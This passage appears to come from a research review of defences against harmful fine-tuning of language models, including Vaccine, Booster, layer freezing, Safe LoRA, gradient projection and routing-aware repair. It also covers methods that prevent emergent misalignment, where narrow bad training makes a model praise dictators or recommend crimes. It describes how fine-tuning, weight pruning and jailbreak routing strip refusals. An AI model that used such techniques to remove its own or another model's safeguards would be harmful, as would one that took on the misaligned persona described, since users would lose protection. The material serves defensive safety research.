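Larger perturbations gave more protection but reduced task accuracy. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2% and task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. The direction of the perturbation also mattered. Random noise strong enough to have much effect on harmful answers ruined the model's ability to learn the task.

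To save time, Huang and colleagues tried adding the perturbation only once every 100 steps, and the share of harmful answers rose only slightly, from 50.4% to 51.0%. Even adding it once every 10,000 steps gave 53.2%, compared with 59.2% for ordinary alignment. This is hard to explain. A handful of perturbed steps may be enough, or differences of this size may partly reflect chance.

### Perturbing fewer layers

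Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that perturbing every layer can be counterproductive. When they perturbed about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, 14.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, compared with 23.8% when they perturbed all 32.

Their method uses 200 harmful examples to estimate which layers matter. It samples layers in proportion to the length of their gradients, so layers with gradients of length 6, 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At each step it trains and perturbs eight sampled layers and freezes the rest. This cuts memory use from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card.

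When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 30.9% of answers were harmful after ordinary alignment, 23.8% after Vaccine and 15.0% after Targeted Vaccine. With 40% harmful data, the heaviest attack, the figures were 79.2%, 59.9% and 48.3%. Targeted Vaccine clearly did better than Vaccine, though it still left nearly half the answers harmful under that attack. It differs from Vaccine in both its sampling and its freezing of layers, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

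### Booster: slowing down harmful learning

Booster moves the defence from activations to weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reason that harmful fine-tuning works because each step on harmful data makes harmful answers more likely, so they train the model to make such steps less productive. If $f$ is the alignment loss and $h$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

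$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The second $h$ is the harmful loss after one simulated step of size $\alpha$ of harmful fine-tuning. Suppose that step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If training changes the weights so that the same step lowers the loss only to 1.9, the penalty falls to 0.5.

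TAR and Booster both simulate an attack during training, but TAR aims for high uncertainty after the attack, whereas Booster penalises only the drop in the loss on harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues tried to keep that loss itself high after the simulated step, the model collapsed into repeating a single word. After alignment, the loss on harmful answers was 1.74 with Booster and 3.92 with ordinary training, so the Booster model gave harmful answers a higher probability, but it was slower to learn them.

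When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, models aligned with Booster gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% for Vaccine and 33.7% for ordinary alignment. Task accuracy was about the same for all three. Booster takes three passes per training step, but it damaged general ability less than Vaccine did. Before any customer fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 13.8% with ordinary alignment, 13.4% with Booster and 9.5% with Vaccine.

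The defence depends on having suitable harmful examples. Fifty were enough, but with 20, 54.0% of answers were harmful. The defender's examples also came from the same dataset as the attacker's, which makes the test easier. The defence is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, far more than with no defence. Huang and colleagues found that the best settings differ between customer tasks, but a provider has to choose them before seeing any of those tasks. When the customer's data consisted of general instructions, Booster reduced harmful answers only slightly, from 40.7% with ordinary alignment to 36.7%.

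### Safer content or firmer refusals?

Vaccine perturbs activations and Booster simulates changes to weights, so a provider can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a small alignment set of 500 examples. Across customer datasets of different sizes, an average of 62.1% of answers were harmful with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, returned to the combination to separate two reasons a fine-tuned model can be safe. It may still refuse, or what it writes when it doesn't refuse may be fairly harmless. They measured each on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on 500 harmful examples. For content they used OpenAI's moderation score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for safer text.

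| Method | Moderation score after the attack | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Booster combined | 0.315 | 20% |
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |

Before the attack, all three models refused every request. Akram and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which perturbing activations makes the content safer and dampening harmful updates preserves refusals.

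The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is very thin. They tested ten prompts, so the difference between 50% and 20% is only three refusals, which could easily be chance. When they retrained the combined model with identical settings, it refused four prompts. Stronger activation perturbations tended to lower the moderation score, from 0.340 at $\rho = 0.5$ to 0.221 at $\rho = 4$. Strengthening the Booster term had no consistent effect on refusals, though its strongest setting also lowered the moderation score.

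The Booster term may have had little effect. Akram and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's default. In the original Booster tests, 25.6% of answers were still harmful at $\lambda = 0.1$. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the "Booster only" model may have been close to an ordinary aligned model. The experiment included no ordinary aligned model for comparison.

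The question is still worth asking because a single harmfulness score can hide the difference between a refusal and an evasive or useless answer. A provider whose product must visibly decline dangerous requests needs refusals to survive fine-tuning, while one that mainly wants to avoid giving harmful help could accept either. Answering the question would take many more prompts, repeated runs and a judge that checks whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

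### More steps and higher learning rates

The protection weakens as the customer's dataset grows. Huang and colleagues varied the number of examples while keeping 10% of them harmful. They made 20 passes over each dataset, so training took 1,000 steps on the smallest and 5,000 on the largest.

| Customer examples | Harmful answers, ordinary alignment | Harmful answers, Vaccine | Harmful answers, Booster |
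|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Once fine-tuning reached 2,500 examples, Vaccine made almost no difference. Booster still helped, but half the answers were harmful. *Panacea* (2025) tested Vaccine and RepNoise over increasing numbers of steps and also concluded that enough fine-tuning overcomes them. Datasets of this size are modest for a paying customer, so these defenses can fail without an unusual attack.

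Higher learning rates have a similar effect. In the *Antidote* experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which a fifth were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 66.0% of answers were harmful with Vaccine and 70.3% without it. At 10⁻⁵, the rate used in the original Vaccine tests, the figures were 79.4% and 80.1%. The LoRA matrices were also much larger than in the original tests, which may have made the attack stronger.

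A provider could protect the model by capping the learning rate, but customers would then gain little from fine-tuning. The Vaccine model solved 25.5% of the mathematics problems after training at 10⁻⁵, 10.9% at 10⁻⁶, and only 1.8% at 10⁻⁷, where Vaccine's advantage was largest.

Zloczower and colleagues tested Vaccine against a stronger attacker, who has the model's weights and trains only on harmful data. At the highest learning rate they tested, the harmfulness of a Vaccine-trained Llama-2 model rose from 0.013 to 0.393 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%.

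*Antibody* (2026), a successor to Booster, adds protection during the customer's fine-tuning because alignment-stage defences may not withstand long fine-tuning or high learning rates. The *Booster* experiments support that choice. When the customer's 2,000 examples were mostly mathematics problems, 38.5% of answers were harmful with Booster alone. Adding Lisa, which keeps returning to the alignment data during the customer's fine-tuning, cut this to 2.0% but also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 21.3% to 16.1%.

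## Does protecting certain layers or subspaces keep a model safe during fine-tuning?

Vaccine and Booster prepare a model before a customer fine-tunes it. A provider can also restrict the fine-tuning itself, either by freezing part of the network or by removing part of each change to the weights. Both restrictions assume that safe behaviour depends on a small part of the network and that the model can learn a customer's task without changing that part.

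### Finding the part that matters

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* compares how the vectors for malicious and ordinary questions change as they pass through a model. It identifies a few adjacent middle layers that are crucial for telling the two kinds of question apart, and calls them safety layers.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched at a finer scale in Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how much the loss $L$ would change if a single weight $W_{ij}$ became zero:

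$$I_{ij} = \left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

They computed this score separately on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, then picked the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

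A weight matrix is also a sum of simple components, called ranks, and Wei and colleagues isolated the safety-critical ones in a similar way. Deleting the one rank out of 4,096 that mattered most for safety cut general accuracy to 38%, so that rank clearly mattered for general ability too. They then removed any overlap with the 96 ranks most important for general ability before deleting the top six safety ranks. This left accuracy at 58%, and the model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests.

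Another way to look for the safety-relevant part is to subtract the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The main directions of $V$ span an alignment subspace, which lies in the weights rather than the activations. This subspace is easy to compute because many developers release both versions of a model. However, alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so $V$ contains much more than safety.

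Deleting part of a model can show that its safety depends on that part, but not that freezing the part will keep the model safe when fine-tuning changes the rest.

### Freezing the safety layers

The *Safety Layers* study proposes defending a model by freezing its safety layers and fine-tuning only the other layers on the customer's data. This largely preserved refusal when the data consisted of ordinary instructions or contained backdoors, while full fine-tuning on the same data destroyed it.

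Freezing individual weights worked less well. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. Freezing 67% of all weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23% when they fine-tuned on 10 examples, but only from 94% to 89% with 100 examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

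Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this explanation directly on six chat models:

1. Fine-tune a model on 100 harmful examples, so that it stops refusing.
2. Run the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, replace the damaged model's activations with the original's for every token.
3. Find the shallowest layer at which this brings back at least half of the refusals that the swap can restore.
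4. Freeze every layer up to that point and repeat the attack from the start.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers. The original model refused 92–96% of harmful requests, but after the second attack it refused at most 1%, the same as with no layers frozen. The other five models refused at most 4%.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the swap on the Llama model they had attacked with frozen layers. The original model's activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onwards, compared with layer 15 in the first attack. The first attack had disrupted refusal in the lower half of the network. When freezing prevented this, training produced the same behaviour in the upper layers.

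The researchers also froze the safety layers that the earlier study reported for four models, including layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After harmful fine-tuning, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the models gave similar rates.

One reason may be that the model can still largely recognize harmful requests after the attack. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the original Llama model to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged model. Probes on base models without alignment training did almost as well. Layers that distinguish malicious questions from ordinary ones may therefore hold an ability from pretraining, which the model keeps even after it stops acting on it.

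Freezing did have some effect on the models' answers. Across the six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe despite containing no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. The share of unsafe answers fell from 89–95% to 23–63% on OLMo-2-13B but hardly changed on Llama.

Freezing layers also helps when only a little of the fine-tuning data is harmful. With the first 18 layers frozen, Llama kept refusing after training on 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned its task. At 15%, the refusal rate dropped to between 8% and 14%. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental contamination, but an attacker can get around it by supplying more harmful examples.

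*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that safety neurons may also serve general abilities. Its method, RSN-Tune, separates safety neurons from those used for general abilities before the customer's fine-tuning starts. This should reduce accidental damage to safety, but it wouldn't prevent fine-tuning from changing other neurons in ways that bypass the safety neurons.

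### Projecting the weight update

A provider can let every layer change but restrict the direction of the change. *Safe LoRA* (2024) does this after fine-tuning and needs no extra data or training. For each layer, it multiplies the LoRA update $\Delta W$ by an alignment matrix $C$, built from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. If the result points in a sufficiently different direction from the original update, the method uses the projected version:

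$$\Delta W \;\rightarrow\; C\,\Delta W \quad\text{if}\quad \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W) < \tau$$

Suppose an update had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the alignment subspace was the horizontal axis. The projection would be (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original update. The update would stay unchanged if the threshold $\tau$ were 0.5, but at 0.7 it would lose its vertical part and anything the model had learned through it. There is no standard threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested values between 0.1 and 1.0.

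SaLoRA, a LoRA variant from 2025, builds the protection into the adapter by adding a safety module that stays fixed while the rest of the adapter is trained on the customer's data.

*CSULoRA* (2026) also starts from the difference between aligned and base weights, but uses the resulting subspace in nearly the opposite way to Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies inside the alignment subspace, on the theory that straying from it is dangerous, while CSULoRA shrinks that part, on the theory that changes there overwrite alignment. Both papers report lower risk with most of the task performance intact. These results are puzzling if the subspace really contains safety, and *CSULoRA* acknowledges that the subspace is only a proxy, which may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning.

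Projections like Safe LoRA's may help partly because they make the update smaller. Lee and colleagues compared such a projection with shrinking the whole update by a matching amount. The projection restored more refusals than shrinking did after ordinary attacks, but it did no better when the attacker had anticipated such repairs during training.

They also tried deleting the two strongest directions of the update, whatever those were. This brought refusal back to 76–100% on four models after short fine-tuning runs. The repair recovered only 35% of the original refusal rate when they trained Llama for eight passes over the data instead of three, and none of it against an attack designed to defeat the repair.

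### Gradient projection

Safe LoRA corrects the finished update, whereas gradient projection corrects every training step. The developer first computes the gradients of the losses that should not change, and finds directions at right angles to one another that span them. If these directions, each of length 1, are the columns of a matrix $U$, the training gradient $g$ becomes

$$g' = g - U\,(U^{\top} g)$$

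The product $U^{\top}g$ measures how much of the gradient lies along each protected direction, and the subtraction removes that part.

Orthogonality matters because a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes a protected loss $L$ by approximately $\nabla L\cdot\Delta\theta$, which is zero when the two vectors are orthogonal. For example, suppose the protected loss has the gradient (−2, 0), the new task has the gradient (3, 4), and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.4), which raises the protected loss by about 0.6. Projection turns the task gradient into (0, 4), so the step becomes (0, −0.4), which still trains the model on the new task but leaves the protected loss about the same.

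To protect safety from a customer's task, the developer would take $U$ from safety examples and $g$ from the customer's data. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) similarly aims to improve the task while preserving the model's behaviour on harmful prompts. It combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a null space. An update $\Delta W$ lies in the null space of a set of activations if $\Delta W x = 0$ for every activation $x$ in the set. If those activations come from harmful prompts and earlier layers don't change the layer's input, its output on them stays the same.

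Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead use the formula to protect general ability from safety training. They take $U$ from small sets of general examples, in areas such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and $g$ from the safety data. The method recomputes the protected directions at regular intervals because they shift as the weights change.

Sun and colleagues trained models on safe answers and then with DPO. Across tests of safety and general ability, projection raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that projection can make safety training do less harm to a model's general ability. The results don't show whether the safety survives a customer's fine-tuning, because the method places no limit on later training.

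In both uses, the guarantee covers only small steps and only the losses the developer chose to protect. Many small steps can add up to a large change, and a harmful request unlike the safety examples may depend on directions outside $U$.

### Do safety and ordinary tasks use different directions?

Projection can protect safety without losing much useful learning only if the two mostly use different directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the data, and then projected the update onto the main directions of the alignment subspace.

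Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B raised its accuracy on mathematics from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update along the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.69, which is about a third of the gain in accuracy and two-fifths of the rise in harmfulness. A random subspace of the same size gave 64% and 1.57, so the alignment directions were no better than a random subspace at filtering out harm.

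Removing the alignment directions didn't work either. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of them, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but accuracy on mathematics fell faster. They conclude that these are simply the directions in which changing the weights has a large effect, good or bad.

They also measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the overlap was greatest between harmful fine-tuning and fine-tuning on mathematics. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, because harmful fine-tuning and alignment should both act on such a subspace, in opposite ways.

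*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the main directions of a safety update with those of the model's existing weights, on a scale where 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when safety training used LoRA and above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. This helps explain why safety training with LoRA does little damage to general ability. The result doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because it compares the safety update with the model's existing weights, not with the updates from a customer's later fine-tuning.

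The overlap they found between the largest directions doesn't rule out a small direction that is specific to safety, and Lee and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless prompts quite well. Wei and colleagues isolated safety-critical weights, but only after excluding the weights that mattered for general ability. A defence that uses the largest directions of the alignment update skips that step.

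### Safety that depends on routing

Training can bypass the part of a network responsible for a behavior even when that part isn't frozen. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this during safety training, as reported in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their main test model, OLMoE, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

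Researchers trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of jailbreak. The share of harmless answers rose from 10–47%, depending on the jailbreak, to 99–100%. They then made the trained model use the original model's routing while it processed the prompt, leaving the trained experts unchanged, and the share fell to 54–61%.

By this measure, roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement came from routing jailbreak prompts to experts that were already safe, rather than from changing the unsafe ones. An attacker who finds a prompt that reaches the unsafe experts could bring the harmful behaviour back.

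Liang and colleagues' method, RASA, compares successful jailbreak prompts with plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses, and selects the experts that the jailbreaks activate more often. It first trains only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbreak prompts like the plain ones. RASA alternates between these two phases.

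The RASA model still gave harmless answers 94–96% of the time after its original routing was restored. This is partly because RASA keeps routing close to the original, so restoring it changes little. Tests on the experts themselves are more convincing. Restoring the original versions of the selected experts in the repaired model lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Moving the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

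Liang and colleagues also designed an attack to steer prompts away from the repaired experts. It succeeded 60% of the time against full fine-tuning and 12% against RASA. But the repair doesn't always extend to other jailbreaks. A Qwen model trained only on persuasive prompts answered all of those harmlessly but gave no harmless answers under a different jailbreak.

RASA shows that a small part of a network can be the right place to repair safety. It tested the repair only against prompt attacks, not against further fine-tuning. Repairing particular experts could fail in the same way as freezing layers if an attacker can train the other experts.

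### Why formulaic refusals fade

Safety training may also be fragile because of the answers it teaches. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same four words, "I cannot provide information". No opening was nearly as common among its replies to harmless requests. They call a stock refusal an outlier because it is unlike the model's normal writing and depends very little on the request.

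They attribute this to the model learning such a refusal as an isolated habit, with few links to its general language ability. In one test, a model learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal in roughly 100 steps, about as quickly as it learned to answer them with a fixed, irrelevant sentence. The fixed refusal also produced a gradient about eight times as large as the gradient from a natural response that addressed the particular request, which means it required a much larger correction to the model's usual output.

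To make refusals last longer, Zhang and colleagues had chat models explain why each request was harmful and suggest a safer alternative. They trained base models on either these responses or fixed refusals, together with ordinary instructions. They then fine-tuned the trained models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model and safety answers | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
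|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 28.8% | 58.7% |

After the harmless fine-tuning, every model was safer with natural answers than with fixed ones, but only the Llama result clearly shows that safety lasted better. On Llama, harmful answers rose by 25.5 percentage points with natural answers and 38.0 with fixed ones. The rises were similar on Mistral, and on Qwen the rise was slightly larger with natural answers. On those two models, most or all of the final advantage was already present before the harmless fine-tuning.

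Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns a text lower probability. Safety training on answers with lower perplexity tended to last better through fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all of them. Natural answers are also longer and more varied than stock refusals, and the experiments don't fully separate the effects of perplexity, length and variety. When the researchers used DPO instead, natural answers lowered the final rate of harmful answers by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

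## Can removing a concept during fine-tuning control what a model generalises?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also give the model habits that go far beyond anything in its training data. If a developer can find the concept behind such a habit in the model's activations, they can try to prevent fine-tuning from relying on it while the model still learns its task.

### Emergent misalignment

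The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. A model trained this way may praise dictators or recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). In Betley's tests, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked to show the effect, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

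When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. What the model picks up therefore seems to depend on the apparent intent behind the code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this in terms of personas, the characters a model can write as. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over personas $p$:

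$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Every example of insecure code looks like a malicious programmer wrote it, so fine-tuning on these examples raises the probability of that persona on all prompts. Suppose the malicious persona gives a misaligned answer 90% of the time and other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability from 1% to 20%, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.9% to 18%.

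The effect is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Reckless medical advice worsened alignment in all 12 models they trained on it. The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and got misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA but only 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

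In most of these experiments, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The questions and judges differ between studies, so rates of misaligned answers are comparable only within a study.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It has four steps:

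1. Fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations with the original model's to find candidate directions. These can be the directions along which the activations vary most, or the directions of SAE latents.
2. Have people interpret the candidates and choose the ones that stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out of the activations on every training pass.
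4. Run the finished model without the projection.

Suppose an activation is $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and the unwanted concept has the direction $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The part of $h$ along $v$ is $2 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.2$. Subtracting $2.2\,v = (0, 1.32, 1.76)$ leaves $(2, -0.32, 0.24)$.

Suppose training adds one more unit of $v$ to express the concept more strongly, which makes the activation $(2, 1.6, 2.8)$. The projection again gives $(2, -0.32, 0.24)$. Later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the change can't reduce the loss at that point in the network. The model has to learn to do the task without using this direction. Switching off the projection afterwards restores whatever the model had already learned about the concept.

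According to Drake and Eberstadt, the original experiments reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. The drawback is that somebody has to interpret the directions for each model, and the SAE-based version also needs an SAE for that model. The developer also has to train at least twice, because the directions come from a fine-tuned model that has already become misaligned.

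Drake and Eberstadt tried a version without the interpretation step. They took the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers, and projected it out in the later layers while training Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on insecure code. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 10.4% when they removed the random direction, so it kept most of the narrow skill. They did one training run for each condition.

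### Preventative steering

Another method, from Chen and colleagues, adds the unwanted concept instead of deleting it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how it works for an "evil" trait. The developer has the model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, and subtracts the average activations to get a persona vector $e$. During fine-tuning, the activations at one layer become

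$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, e$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

A simplified calculation shows why adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the training data are easiest to predict when activations have a component of 3 along the evil direction, and the original model has a component of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3. If steering already supplies it, the weights don't have to change, and the component returns to 0 when steering stops. If steering supplies 5, fine-tuning changes the weights to supply −2, so the model is less evil than the original once steering stops.

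Preventative steering cut misalignment on unrelated questions by an average of 96.6% when Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. It works less well on some other traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested it on three models with training data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89–100% of the time. With the strongest steering tested, Llama-3.1-8B was still sycophantic 28% of the time, and the two Qwen models 60% and 76%. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three.

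Steering also changed how the models responded to harmful requests, although it hardly affected their general knowledge or coherence. On Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination steering lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%. Most of this drop came at steering strengths that left hallucination above 96%, so the vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Without steering, the hallucination data had apparently damaged refusals, and steering may largely have prevented this.

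This side effect is sometimes unwanted. On Llama, sycophancy steering raised the HarmBench rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. These results come from single runs, and the changes from sycophancy steering are small, but they give developers a reason to test refusals separately whenever they steer a model away from an unrelated trait.

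### When steering away makes a model worse

Subtracting the evil direction during training increased misalignment in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Averaged over three training seeds, 24.2% of answers were misaligned without steering and 49.7% with strong steering away from the evil persona. Steering along a random direction of the same length gave 15.5–19.4%.

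The calculation for preventative steering also accounts for this result. If fitting the data requires a component of 3 and steering subtracts 4, the weights have to supply 7, and all 7 remain when steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt similarly explain that subtraction increases the training pressure to build the persona, and the model overcompensates.

In an earlier version of this experiment, which used one seed per condition, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt have since repeated it, and misalignment rose by 23 to 27 percentage points with every seed. It is still uncertain whether the effect occurs in larger models or other model families.

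They conclude that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that subtracting a fixed vector can backfire on such data. Projection deletes the component whatever its size, so making the component larger during training doesn't offset the removal. Nadaf used projection on a model trained on openly bad advice, and it prevented misalignment.

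### Projecting out a persona the model already has

Nadaf looked for the persona in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations therefore had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and kept four main directions of difference in each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

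Fine-tuning the model on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When the shared subspace was projected out of the activations at three layers during fine-tuning, none were misaligned. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Projecting out the shared subspace also made the answers more coherent, so the drop doesn't come from a broken model writing nonsense that the judge can't count as misaligned.

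The random control matched the number of dimensions removed but not how heavily the model uses them, and deleting a heavily used subspace might disrupt training whatever the subspace represents. Nadaf ruled out one version of this concern, that the effect came from the persona subspace's overlap with a direction for behaving like an assistant. With that overlap removed, the projection still reduced misalignment to zero.

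Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Projecting it out of a misaligned model as it ran removed only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace is therefore enough to cause the behaviour, but a model that has learned to be misaligned may no longer depend on it completely, which favours intervening while the model is still learning.

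### What the loss of the narrow task means

The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow training task. The share of answers that followed the task fell from 90.2% to 0.0%, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 percentage points of its original level.

Nadaf's measure of task-following makes the collapse hard to interpret. The narrow task was to give bad advice, and an answer counted as following it if the judge gave it a low enough alignment score. Anything that makes all the model's answers well aligned will therefore push this measure to zero, regardless of what changed inside the model. So the collapse is mostly the same finding as the fall in misalignment, measured on different questions. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on harmless data still followed its task perfectly under the projection.

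The model may have lost only the tendency to be reckless, or it may have lost the ability to portray a bad character at all. Asking it to write dialogue for a villain or testing its general abilities could distinguish these possibilities, but Nadaf ran no such tests on this model.

Whether losing the narrow behaviour is a problem depends on why the bad data were there. If a customer uploaded bad medical advice by mistake, the provider would be glad that the model didn't learn it. But Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that generates realistic wrong advice for testing medical students. A customer building such a model needs the narrow behaviour without the broad one.

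Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. After training on insecure code, Kaczér and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers to 51.3% of coding questions with preventative steering and 51.6% without it. After training on bad legal advice, steering reduced its misaligned answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 3.9%. One explanation is that a model can learn to leave out a security check without taking on a malicious character, whereas giving reckless advice is part of that character. Drake and Eberstadt's projection also preserved most of the model's ability to write insecure code. If this explanation is right, removing a concept works best when the model can learn the task without it.

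### BLOCK-EM: limiting selected features

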